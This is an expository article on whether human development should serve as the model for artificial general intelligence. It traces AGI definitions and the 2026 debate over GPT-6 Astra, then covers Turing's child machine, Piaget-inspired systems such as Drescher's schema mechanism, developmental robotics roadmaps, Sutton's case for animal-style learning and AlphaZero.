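# Human-level and non-anthropomorphic general intelligence: the dispute over using human development as the model for AGI

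## What is in dispute when people speak of human-level machine intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that could do, or learn to do, a very wide range of tasks, unlike a chess program, which does only one. How wide the range must be is unsettled, and people who try to settle it nearly always compare the machine with human beings. Some describe a machine that matches a skilled adult, while others picture one that starts with as little as an infant has and develops from there. The comparison can concern the goal, the way the machine learns or the way it works inside, and many people accept it in one respect but reject it in another.

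In autumn 2026 the question is being debated in business as well as in research. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that an AGI era had begun (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, agreed that AGI had arrived. OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition or a test.

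Researchers who have used the term for decades do not agree either, as Musser found when he interviewed several of them that month for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first models that could handle language, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness does not consider a system AGI if it must first take in the entire internet; he expects AGI to have read far less than a person and to learn better. Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularize the term, has been using Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. In a similar dispute in *Nature* earlier in the year, Chen and colleagues argued that the leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro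 and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this is true only if one redefines a term that used to mean flexible competence in unfamiliar situations.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing how well a system performs with how widely it can be applied, two things that Agüera y Arcas separates. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and useless for anything else, while early language models could write about almost anything, but badly. "Human-level" sounds like a measure of performance, but people often use it to mean breadth as well.

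### Where the terms came from

The founders of the field had no separate term for general ability because that was what they meant by "artificial intelligence". According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), John McCarthy coined the term in 1955, and it was originally defined as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. Chess looked like a good place to start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would come very close to ultra-intelligence. Programs eventually reached that strength, but their ability was limited to chess. According to *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General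 Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), most of the field had by then settled for systems that match or beat people at one specific task.

Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, tried in 2005 to restore the larger goal. He argued that real human-level AI would require machines that could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. He proposed this "employment test" as a replacement for the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation fools a judge into taking it for a person. His lecture slides compared the two tests and listed sample occupations, including receptionist, computer programmer, financial examiner and housekeeping cleaner. Nilsson first required that programs be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. He later required only the capability to automate the work, whether or not anyone does so, partly because many present jobs will disappear, as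 making buggy whips did.

The essay from MIRI favours Nilsson's test but concedes it is a little unfair. Probably no single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of occupations, so a machine that passed them all would surpass every individual human and match only the workforce as a whole. Nilsson also wanted researchers to stop automating jobs one at a time and build a single educable system, with a limited set of built-in abilities, that people could then teach. This advice is separate from the test, since a machine could pass without anyone having taught it in Nilsson's sense.

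The term "artificial general intelligence" has two origins. The earlier known one is Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on future weapons. Mark Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could take the place of a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. He wrote that engineers might model such systems on the brain but did not have to, and he expected them to be "only roughly anthropomorphic".

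The term's wider use has a separate origin. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought that title too controversial and asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but the main alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Another advantage was that "general" recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only after the book came out in 2005. He admits that "general" is problematic, since every real intelligence will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

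Once companies adopted the term, its meaning became more economic. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which is close to Nilsson's test but requires machines to outperform people rather than match them. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) also cite a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at 100 billion dollars of profit. They take the variety of definitions as evidence that the term mostly serves the interests of whoever is using it. Huang's usage gives them some support. Some months before Astra, he said that AGI was here, but his working definition, reported in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, was an agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at zero.

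### Human-level and human-like

The terms "human-level intelligence" and "human-like intelligence" are often used interchangeably in this dispute. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) distinguishes them. Human-level intelligence is thinking as well as people do, human-like intelligence is thinking in the way people do, and neither implies the other.

Chess shows that a machine can reach human-level performance without working the way humans do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It had a clever way of scoring positions, but Connell and Livingston (2007), in *Four Paths to AI*, attribute most of its strength to a deep search of the game tree, the branching set of positions that could follow from each move. It examined positions by the million, which no human player does. Newell and colleagues had allowed for this possibility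 in 1958, when they wrote that there might be a trick that stands to human thought as the wheel stands to the leg, though they saw no sign of one.

ACT-R is an example of the reverse case. It is a computer model of the mind that psychologists have developed over several decades from data on behaviour and the brain. Researchers use it to simulate a person doing a laboratory task such as mental arithmetic, and a good simulation takes about as long as people do and makes mistakes where they do. ACT-R would nevertheless do very badly as a general worker.

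Today's language models have passed human performance on advanced mathematics, yet users keep finding failures that look nothing like human ones. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of a model that answers a question perfectly in one wording and struggles with it in another. It is therefore consistent to be impressed by how well these models perform and struck by how unlike people they are.

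### Three claims

The distinction between level and likeness is still too coarse, because a machine can resemble people in how it learned but not in how it works, or the reverse. The claims that a machine performs at a human level, that it learned as people do, and that it works as people do therefore need separate treatment.

- The target claim: human ability is the right goal and measure for AGI.
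- The path claim: a general intelligence must acquire its abilities by the route, or in the order, that animals or children do.
- The mechanism claim: a general intelligence must work internally like a brain.

In 2007, Connell and Livingston listed the simulation of nerve tissue, the imitation of animals and the imitation of child development as separate approaches to AI, though they classed all three as "emulation". The claims about target, path and mechanism are also separate, and a person can accept one without the others. OpenAI's charter definition involves only the target claim, since any machine that outperforms people at most economically valuable work would qualify, however it developed and whatever its internal mechanism. The path claim doesn't require human ability as a goal. One project that Connell and Livingston cite trained a robot to fetch and recycle coloured objects much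 as a trainer teaches a dog, and a researcher might insist that all real intelligence starts this way without being interested in reaching human ability. Similarly, a laboratory could copy a brain's mechanism without aiming for human ability, for example by simulating a mouse's brain cell by cell. An exact copy of an adult human brain would have both human ability and a brain's mechanism, but would not have gone through a childhood of its own.

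The claims are logically independent, but arguments can still link them. For example, someone may hold that only a brain-like machine will ever reach human level, which is a prediction that needs its own evidence.

The claims also differ in what could refute them. The path and mechanism claims are about how general intelligence must arise and work, so a single general intelligence that arose or worked differently would refute the corresponding claim. But everyone would first have to agree that the machine was a general intelligence, which would raise the same dispute as over Astra. The target claim is partly about what people ought to want and how they ought to measure it, and building a machine could not refute that part.

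### How present systems learn

Placing actual positions on these claims takes a little knowledge of how engineers build such systems.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Instead of writing rules for the task, programmers start with random weights, feed in examples and measure how far the output is from what they wanted. A procedure then repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The name comes from a rough likeness between the units and nerve cells, but people can build neural networks without accepting the mechanism claim.

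A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that processes text. Engineers cut the text into short pieces, either whole words or parts of words, and the network assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. To write an answer, the program picks a likely piece, adds it to the passage and runs the network again.

Pretraining is the first and largest phase of making an LLM. The network goes through an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and predicts each next piece. The training procedure adjusts the weights according to how well each prediction matched the actual text. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the correct answers. Musser explains that predicting words well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions.

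In reinforcement learning, a learner improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, which is a number that rates the result, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The main difference from pretraining is that nobody shows the learner the right action, whereas in pretraining the right answer is whatever the text contains. Engineers also use reinforcement learning on language models. They give a model the same mathematics problem many times, check the answers with a program, and strengthen whatever led to the correct ones. OpenAI credits Astra to advances in both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

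### Where some positions fall

The table sets out five positions. Adams and colleagues drew up their roadmap at a workshop in 2009. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wants machines that learn as animals do, from the results of their own actions. Greg Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models are going to reach AGI. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an equation for an ideal decision-maker that no computer could run in full.

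| Position | Target: human ability as goal and measure | Path: learning as animals or children do | Mechanism: working like a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-raising roadmap (Adams and colleagues) | Yes | In outline: milestones run from birth to adulthood | No: a digital computer, with many designs allowed |
| Sutton's animal-style learner | No: the interest is in what people share with other animals | Yes | No |
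| Text-trained language model | Yes, on OpenAI's definition | No: it starts from a vast written record | No |
| Purely mathematical agent (AIXI) | No | No | No |
| Simulation of nerve tissue | Not necessarily | No | Yes |

Two of these entries are less exact than they look. Adams and colleagues arranged their milestones by a child's growth mainly because they needed a common frame for comparing results across projects, and they left the routes between milestones open, which is a weaker commitment than "must". The language model's training skips the stages of childhood, but people wrote almost everything it learns from, so it takes a great deal from humans without developing as they do.

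The mechanism claim also has weaker versions. Connell and Livingston remark that aeroplanes do not need feathers or flapping. The roboticist Rodney Brooks accepts that a human-level machine may not have to work much like a person, but he takes more from the comparison with flight. Aeroplanes fly faster and further than anything built like a bird would, but they still cannot perch in a tall tree. Engineers also kept studying birds, which is how jets came to have winglets at the ends of their wings. A researcher can likewise look to brains and children for ideas and still reject the path and mechanism claims as worded here.

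## Where did the plan to raise a machine through childhood stages come from, and how was it meant to work?

The idea of raising a machine like a child is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Turing (1950) proposed it in the paper that introduced his conversation test, because he wanted a quicker way to produce a program that could do well in the test than writing it all by hand. He guessed that such a program would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. Sixty people working steadily at his own rate of about a thousand digits a day might finish it in fifty years, provided they never had to throw anything away.

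### Turing's child machine

Turing thought that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. Programmers could therefore write only the initial state and leave the rest to teaching. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so that the program would be short. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

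Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child program on the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this process with evolution. The structure of the program corresponds to heredity, changes to it correspond to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He thought the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

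Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, which is roughly reinforcement learning. Turing saw that the main weakness of this method was how little it could communicate. If the teacher has no other channel, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of a child who had to learn a poem by guessing, was hit for every wrong guess, and would be very sore by the end. The machine would therefore need a language for taking instructions. One option was to build in a system of logic, so that the machine would start its homework when given the statements "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true". Turing did teach a few things to a simple child machine, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

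Turing's plan has no stages, and he left open even what a machine should learn first. Many people favoured something abstract such as chess, while others would give the machine good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought researchers should try both. His support for the path claim is therefore weak. He proposed a childhood as a way to save programmers' time, and he never said it was the only way to get an adult mind.

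### Piaget's four stages

The stages come from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who based his account of infancy on observations of his own three children. He held that children pass through four stages, each with its own way of thinking. The ages below come from Johnston's *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of programs inspired by Piaget. Adams and colleagues end the preoperational stage at six instead of seven. The tasks are classic ones that Piaget and his collaborators used.

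| Stage | Ages | What the child acquires | A test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | 0–2 | Skills of perceiving and moving; the idea that things go on existing out of sight | An adult hides a toy under a cloth while the infant watches. Young infants do not look for it. |
| Preoperational | 2–7 | Language, mental images, pretend play | The child sits before a model of three mountains and picks the picture that shows what a doll on the far side sees. Children at this stage tend to pick their own view. |
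| Concrete operational | 7–11 | Logical reasoning about real things, classes and quantities | An adult pours water from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one. Children at this stage know that the amount is the same. |
| Formal operational | 11 and over | Reasoning about abstract and hypothetical cases | The child has to find out what makes a pendulum swing faster, which requires changing the length, the weight and the push one at a time. |

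Piaget also had an account of how children advance. His unit of knowledge is the schema, a pattern of action that the child can repeat, such as sucking or grasping. In assimilation, the child applies an existing schema to something new, as when a baby sucks a toy. In accommodation, the child changes the schema to fit the facts. For example, after much groping for the nipple, a baby learns to turn left when the nipple touches its left cheek. Later schemas grow out of earlier ones, so anyone who used the theory as a guide to engineering had a reason to follow its sequence.

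### Drescher's schema mechanism

Piaget described what the machinery of development does but not what is inside it. Gary Drescher (1980), in *Suggestions for Genetic A. I*, proposed to build something that did the same job, starting with the sensorimotor stage. ("Genetic" here refers to genesis, not genes.) He planned to use Piaget's sequence as a guide, because infants learn slowly and make mistakes that look bizarre, and without a guide an engineer could not tell a program that was developing normally from one with a bug. Drescher thought that earlier attempts to make programs learn from scratch had failed partly because they relied on one or two simple tricks. He was willing to build a complicated mechanism, unlike Turing, who had hoped to start with something like a nearly blank notebook.

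*Made-up minds* (Drescher, 1989), a doctoral thesis at MIT, presented the resulting system. Drescher's supervisor was Seymour Papert, who had worked with Piaget in Geneva and had a stake in the debate over how much knowledge must be inborn. In Daily Papert's *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*, Papert argues that the linguist Noam Chomsky considers some grammatical structures unlearnable only because Chomsky's idea of learning is too simple. Papert concedes that a richer set of learning methods would not prove that children actually learn these structures. A working program could at least show how much a learner can acquire when it starts with very little.

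In *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*, Ramstad (1993) rebuilt the system from Drescher's published descriptions. The program controls a simulated robot in a flat seven-by-seven grid containing the robot's body, its one hand and two other objects. The robot has ten actions: four move the hand, four move the gaze, one closes the hand and one opens it. About 140 on/off signals, called items, indicate details such as where the hand is, which squares in view are occupied and whether something is touching the hand. The names of the items and actions are only for human readers, and the program has only numbered items and actions, with no information about which go together.

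Each schema the program learns consists of a context, an action and a result. It predicts that if the context holds and the robot takes the action, the result will follow, but it does not recommend the action. The program also records how reliable each schema has been. It starts with ten schemas, one for each action, that have no context or result.

In the case of the hand touching an object, suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot has closed its hand 200 times while acting at random. The item for "holding something" came on in 15 of those cases and never after any other action. The program compares how often an item switches on when the robot takes an action with how often it switches on otherwise, so it can detect this link even though the result is rare. When the difference is large enough, the program makes a new schema, in this case: (no context) / close hand / holding something.

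The new schema is right but unreliable, so the program looks for conditions under which it works better. For every item, it compares the schema's success rates when the item was on beforehand and when it was off. Most items make no difference. But suppose something was touching the robot's fingers in 20 of the 200 attempts, and all 15 successes were among those 20. The program then creates a more specific schema: something touching the fingers / close hand / holding something. The five failures might be cases in which the fingers were touching the robot's own body, which it cannot pick up. The texture signals from the fingers differ between the body and the object, so schemas that use those signals can be even more reliable. Drescher called the whole procedure marginal attribution.

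Schemas can also form chains. If moving the hand to a certain square results in a touch on the fingers, and a touch on the fingers is the context for a successful grasp, the program can link the two schemas and treat "get hold of the object" as a single new action. It carries out this action through whatever chain of reliable schemas leads there from the current situation.

The most original part of the design lets the program add new signals instead of only combining those it already has. Suppose the robot moves its hand to a certain square and feels an object. The object occasionally shifts among four places, so the schema "move hand there / feel something" succeeds only about a quarter of the time, and no combination of existing items predicts when. But because the object rarely moves, a schema that has just worked will very probably work again. When the program finds a schema that is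 unreliable overall but consistent over short periods, it invents an item that means "this schema would succeed now". A success switches the item on and a failure switches it off. If nothing confirms the item for longer than such a state usually lasts, its value becomes "unknown". While the item is on, the program has a record that something is at that square, even when the hand and gaze are elsewhere. Drescher (1987), in *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning*, proposed this as a model of how infants might come to recognize that objects persist when nobody perceives them. He thought invented items mattered because they are more than logical combinations of existing ones.

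### What the mechanism achieved

Drescher's program ran for about a day on a parallel computer with more than four thousand processors. Starting from the empty schemas, it learned how to grasp, how each movement shifts the hand or the view, and how to bring an object to the centre of the visual field. It also linked sight with movement, so it could predict where the hand would appear after a move. According to Ramstad, it learned these skills in an order that closely matched the one Piaget described.

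Ramstad wanted to know whether the results came from Drescher's ideas or from accidents of his program. He ran his own version 20 times on an ordinary workstation, for roughly two and a half days and 10,000 steps each. The program formed the basic grasping schema in 19 runs, and in 18 of those it added the touch on the fingers. In 16 runs it formed schemas that used texture, which lets it distinguish a graspable object from the body. In nine it learned that the hand must be open first to close reliably. He confirmed 11 of the 12 categories of result that his version could test.

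The replication is good evidence for the statistical learning but weaker evidence for the rest. Ramstad did not fully implement the chained actions, so he could not test ten further categories, and his robot acted at random instead of pursuing goals. The 12 categories he could test concern grasping, looking and moving the hand, and none concerns an object that persists out of sight.

Neither program went beyond infancy. According to Johnston, Drescher concentrated on the first five of Piaget's six sensorimotor substages and presumed that the mechanism would also work for later stages. One practical obstacle was that the program never deletes a schema, and Ramstad found that the time needed for each step rose in proportion to the number of schemas. Drescher's 140 items also solved much of the problem of perception before learning began, because they already divided the world into squares,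 objects and touches. An infant, or a robot with a camera, faces a much larger and messier stream of signals.

### Robots that develop

Developmental robotics is a branch of engineering that tries to give robots abilities using principles from child development. Johnston's review covers dozens of projects, most of which address one part of Piaget's account. Mark Lee and colleagues built a system whose stages do not depend on age. It begins with restrictions on what it can sense and do, practises until it finds nothing new, then lifts a restriction and starts again. Andrew Barto and colleagues rewarded their learner for surprise. The reward fades as an event becomes familiar, so the learner repeats an interesting action for a while and then moves on, much as Piaget described infants doing. Alexander Stoytchev's robot learned about its own body from random movements, the motor equivalent of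 babbling, and then extended this knowledge to tools.

In 1999 Richard Sutton predicted that reinforcement learning would concentrate over the coming decades on constructivism, the view that a mind builds its own representations of the world. *DREAM Architecture* (Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues, 2020), a report on a European project in developmental robotics, still described robots as limited to controlled conditions that their designers know in detail.

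Their explanation concerns the same gap as Drescher's ready-made items. In reinforcement learning, someone has to decide what counts as a situation and what counts as an action. If engineers choose a short list of each, the robot learns quickly but can handle only tasks they foresaw. If the robot starts from raw camera images and motor commands, it could in principle learn anything, but it needs a vast number of useful examples. An arm that moves at random collects few of these because it hardly ever touches an object. Each trial also takes time and wears out the hardware.

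Doncieux and colleagues responded with a staged design. The robot first uses representations supplied by engineers to gather experience. From that experience it builds new representations out of the raw signals, and later learning can proceed without the original ones. The stages were designed to solve an engineering problem and were not based on the timetable of child development. The project split the work into separate modules because no single process could meet all the requirements, which suggests the field was still far from having one mechanism that could develop on its own.

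### Roadmaps for a whole childhood

While roboticists worked on infancy, some AGI researchers planned the whole route to adulthood. Ben Goertzel and Vladimir Bugaj adapted Piaget's stages to programs that reason with uncertain logic. They called their stages infantile, concrete, formal and reflexive, and defined them partly by what a program can do and partly by how it controls its reasoning. An infantile program follows fixed rules to choose its next inference. A concrete one learns from experience which inferences tend to work, a formal one can reason about how it controls its inferences, and a reflexive one can alter its internal structure. These definitions hardly involve sight or movement, so a program could meet them without anything like a child's experience.

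In *AGI Preschool*, Bugaj and Goertzel (2009) proposed a place to teach and test early systems, modelled loosely on a preschool and suited to online virtual worlds. Adams and colleagues describe it in more detail, with areas for blocks, conversation, handling small objects, ball play and acting. Examiners could use the many tests that psychologists already have for small children. The aim was a machine with roughly a young child's range of abilities, not an exact copy of a child's behaviour.

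The broader roadmap from Adams and colleagues has two axes. One follows Piaget's stages, and the other follows the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children learn from other people: speech they later turn into silent thought, tasks they can manage only with help, and the books and tools of their culture. Full human-level intelligence lies at the far corner. The group placed seven test scenarios on this map, including learning video games the developers had never seen and working through a primary school's reading curriculum. Where vision or fine movement was too hard for the machine, a human could do that part.

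The roadmap's tests faced a difficulty that Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) tried to explain in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* They suspected that general intelligence depends on cognitive synergy, meaning that its components achieve much more together than separately. A system with most of the right parts might then do badly on every intermediate test, while a narrow program written for one test does well on it. If they are right, a machine on the correct path need not improve steadily as a child does, and preschool scores would be a poor guide for its developers.

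GoodAI, a Prague company, published the most literal curriculum. In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) define intelligence as the ability to acquire skills that narrow the search for solutions to problems. In their example, a newborn who has to get to an airport will almost certainly never find the way by trial and error, because there are too many things to try. If adults teach her to crawl, then walk, then open doors, each step is a small search that builds on what she can already do.

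In GoodAI's plan, the machine starts with no learned skills, only a built-in capacity to acquire them. A teacher then uses an error signal to train it in simple general skills, including a basic language. Next, the machine learns complex skills from spoken feedback and explores by itself. In the last phase, it is a human-level system that keeps improving. GoodAI followed Piaget in ordering the skills but allowed that other hierarchies might be useful. It was building a simulated toy world, the School for AI, to teach them in.

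Rosa and Feyereisl go further than Turing did, holding that training cannot start in the middle of the roadmap because every skill has to reuse earlier ones. They even count chess as unsolved in their sense, since existing programs did not learn it gradually as one skill among many. This is close to a pure form of the path claim, in which performance does not count unless the machine acquired it by the right route. They acknowledge that teaching might require more human supervision than anyone could provide, and that nobody could guarantee the machine would keep working properly once the teacher's feedback stopped. Early lessons might also bias it permanently, just as a child who can walk everywhere may never discover a better way to travel. They offered the framework as an early analysis that still lacked formal measures of how hard a task is or how well a system learns gradually. The hard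 part, building a program that keeps its old skills and builds on them indefinitely, was still an open problem.

Rodney Brooks used child ages more modestly. In 2018, in the last essay of his series *Steps Toward Super Intelligence*, he proposed four goals for researchers: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He has long argued that the time evolution spent on seeing and moving shows how hard they are, and such everyday abilities dominate his list. *Rodney Brooks on compromising about human-level AI* (2022) explains that he looks to people because they are the only model available and because a machine that has much in common with us would be easier to understand as a partner.

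Brooks's ages are levels of performance in four separate abilities, which a machine could reach in any order. Language models already converse far better than a four-year-old, and many have no body. His milestones belong with the target claim because they use children as a measure but don't require a machine to be raised like a child.

### Doubts about the stages themselves

The builders of these systems borrowed from a theory that psychologists were coming to doubt, at least in its strict form. If a stage were a single way of thinking, a child who entered it should improve on all related tasks at about the same time. Piaget himself knew that this does not happen. Children who understand that flattening a ball of clay doesn't change the amount of clay may take another year or two to accept that its weight stays the same, and longer still for its volume, although the reasoning is the same.

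The results also depend on how the experimenter tests the child. In one well-known experiment, an adult hides a toy several times in one place and then, in full view, in another. Infants often reach for the old place, sometimes while looking at the correct one. When researchers compared the two responses, looking was more accurate. The same infant can therefore seem to be at a later stage when judged by looking than when judged by reaching. Adams and colleagues add that psychologists who study the mind as an information processor often see gradual change where Piaget saw distinct stages. For example, memory for a string of random digits improves steadily through early childhood.

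Defenders of the developmental approach mostly accept this and reply that they never needed rigid stages. As early as 1980, Drescher called the uniformity of a stage "a descriptive invention". For him, a stage is the period in which certain new abilities first become common while older habits continue. He treated Piaget's whole theory as a plausible hypothesis that was useful for debugging. Johnston reduces staging to the principle that later knowledge and skills build on earlier ones. On this view, the stages are an order for teaching that no law of nature requires.

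The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up much of the path claim. Easy lessons plausibly help many kinds of learner with hard ones, but this doesn't show that a child's order is the best one for a machine. Adams and colleagues left the order open because existing projects already differ. Logic-based projects often begin with language and inference and leave perception until later, while robotics projects usually do the opposite, and the group did not want to favour either.

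In *Synthetic Cognitive Development*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2014) give a different argument for development. They argue that general intelligence lies in the process by which new abilities arise, not in a finished set of skills. But they reject the idea that this process must follow a predictable, finite sequence. They suggest that human children develop along similar lines partly because of their genes and partly because parents, other children and society provide fairly stable surroundings. A machine with a different body and different social surroundings could therefore need a long development of its own without passing through the stages of a child.

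## Does general intelligence have to be learned the way animals learn?

A broader version of the path claim is that a machine must learn the way animals do, even if it can skip the stages of childhood. Animals learn throughout their lives by acting, noticing what follows and adjusting, while a language model learns from what people have written and then stops learning. Richard Sutton, David Silver and Yann LeCun all think this difference calls for a new kind of system, and each has started a company to build one.

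### Evolution's timetable

Rodney Brooks argued from evolutionary history in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago. By his dates, humans in roughly their present form appeared only 2.5 million years ago, in the last tenth of one per cent of the history of life, and writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that reasoning, language and expert knowledge must be fairly simple to add once a creature can move about in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive. He concluded that engineers should start with moving and sensing. His own robots had no central reasoner. They had layers that linked sensing directly to action. One layer kept the robot from hitting things and another made it wander, and he added each new layer to a robot that already worked.

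Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that creatures can do a great deal without reasoning. But he argued that some kinds of perception and learning need concepts, so ever better reflexes might never lead to human intelligence.

The time evolution took to produce an ability is also a doubtful measure of its difficulty. Evolution was not aiming at reasoning, which may have appeared late only because its benefits seldom outweighed the drawbacks of a large brain. Language models are also a problem for Brooks, since they passed human performance on advanced mathematics without being able to cross a room, an instance of what roboticists call Moravec's paradox. His defenders can reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies. Brooks's order may then hold for whoever first works out the knowledge, even if a machine can copy it afterwards.

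### Sutton's squirrel

Sutton bases his version of the argument on how animals learn. He made the case at length in September 2025 in *Richard Sutton*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning.

According to Sutton, psychologists know of two basic learning processes in animals: prediction, in which the animal learns what follows what, and trial-and-error control, in which it learns which actions bring reward. Neither needs a teacher to demonstrate the correct action. Learning from examples of the correct output is called supervised learning, and it includes pretraining. Sutton says that supervised learning does not happen in nature, and that even schoolchildren seldom get it in the strict sense. A child can hear that the capital of France is Paris, he says in Sequoia Capital's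 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, but nobody tells the child which muscles to move to say "Paris". He regards language as "a small veneer" on abilities that people share with other animals, and he thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

Sutton argued that language models get no feedback in ordinary use on whether they did well. A model that gives bad advice receives no reward, and its weights don't change in response to what the user does next. He concluded that the model has no goal, and he considers goals the essence of intelligence. Patel objected that models do make predictions, about the next piece of text, and that training corrects them. Sutton answered that this teaches a model what a person would say, not what the world will do in response. Patel also mentioned the models trained by reinforcement learning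 to solve olympiad problems. Sutton conceded that they have a goal of a kind, but thought mathematics was a special case. His reason was that a program can compute what follows from an assumption, whereas it must learn from experience what follows from an action.

Patel's best counterexample came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody could work out alone how to find a seal in the Arctic, kill it and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. That may be true for squirrels, but people would have no semiconductors or mathematics without imitation, and much of the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition of AGI also depends on it.

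Song learning in birds also complicates Sutton's distinction between imitation and trial and error. A young male zebra finch memorizes an adult's song and then practises for weeks until its own song matches. The bird has an example to copy, and Sutton is right that nobody shows it how to move its vocal muscles. But this is a weaker objection to language models than he suggests, because a text model's only actions are producing pieces of text, and its training data contain examples of those.

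### Childhood as a time to explore

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, gives another reason to look to animals. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020) starts from a choice every learner faces, between using what already works and trying something that might work better. Trying new things is risky for a creature that has to feed itself. Children can do it more freely because adults feed and protect them, and Gopnik thinks this is what a long childhood is for. Computer scientists do something similar in simulated annealing, where a program makes large random jumps early in a search and smaller ones later.

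Emily Liquin and Gopnik tested the idea in 2022 with a game in which children and adults chose whether to try a series of blocks. A hidden rule determined whether each block won or lost points. Adults tended to avoid blocks that resembled ones that had lost them points, so they often didn't discover that their first guess about the rule was wrong. Children kept trying such blocks and were more likely to work out the real rule.

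The experiment supports the value of exploration, but it seems to conflict with Sutton's view of animals. A protected period in which mistakes do little harm looks rather like a training phase, which he wants to abolish. Engineers can also make a machine explore without a childhood-like period, as simulated annealing shows.

### The Bitter Lesson and AlphaZero

Sutton's other evidence comes from the history of AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, which helps for a while and then holds the programs back. Simpler methods that improve with more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually overtake them. In a lecture at MIT, he gave the example of computer vision, in which networks that learned their own ways to process images beat programs that used rules people had written for finding edges (*Richard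 Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, The Tech, 2026).

Sutton considers language models both an example of his "bitter lesson" and a possible warning. They use enormous amounts of computation, but much of what they learn is human knowledge, and the internet is finite. Brooks agrees with Sutton about animals but not about the lesson. He replied in 2019 that people had built plenty of knowledge into the winning vision networks, such as the design that makes a network treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

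AlphaZero, a program by Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, is a clear example of learning without human data. Its predecessor AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human players. AlphaZero started with only random weights and the rules of the game. Given a position, its network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. To choose a move, the program uses the network to guide a search through several hundred continuations, then plays the move that comes out best. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the result of the search and its estimate of the winner closer to the game's outcome. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats over millions of games against itself. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the strongest program of the time, after about four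 hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6.

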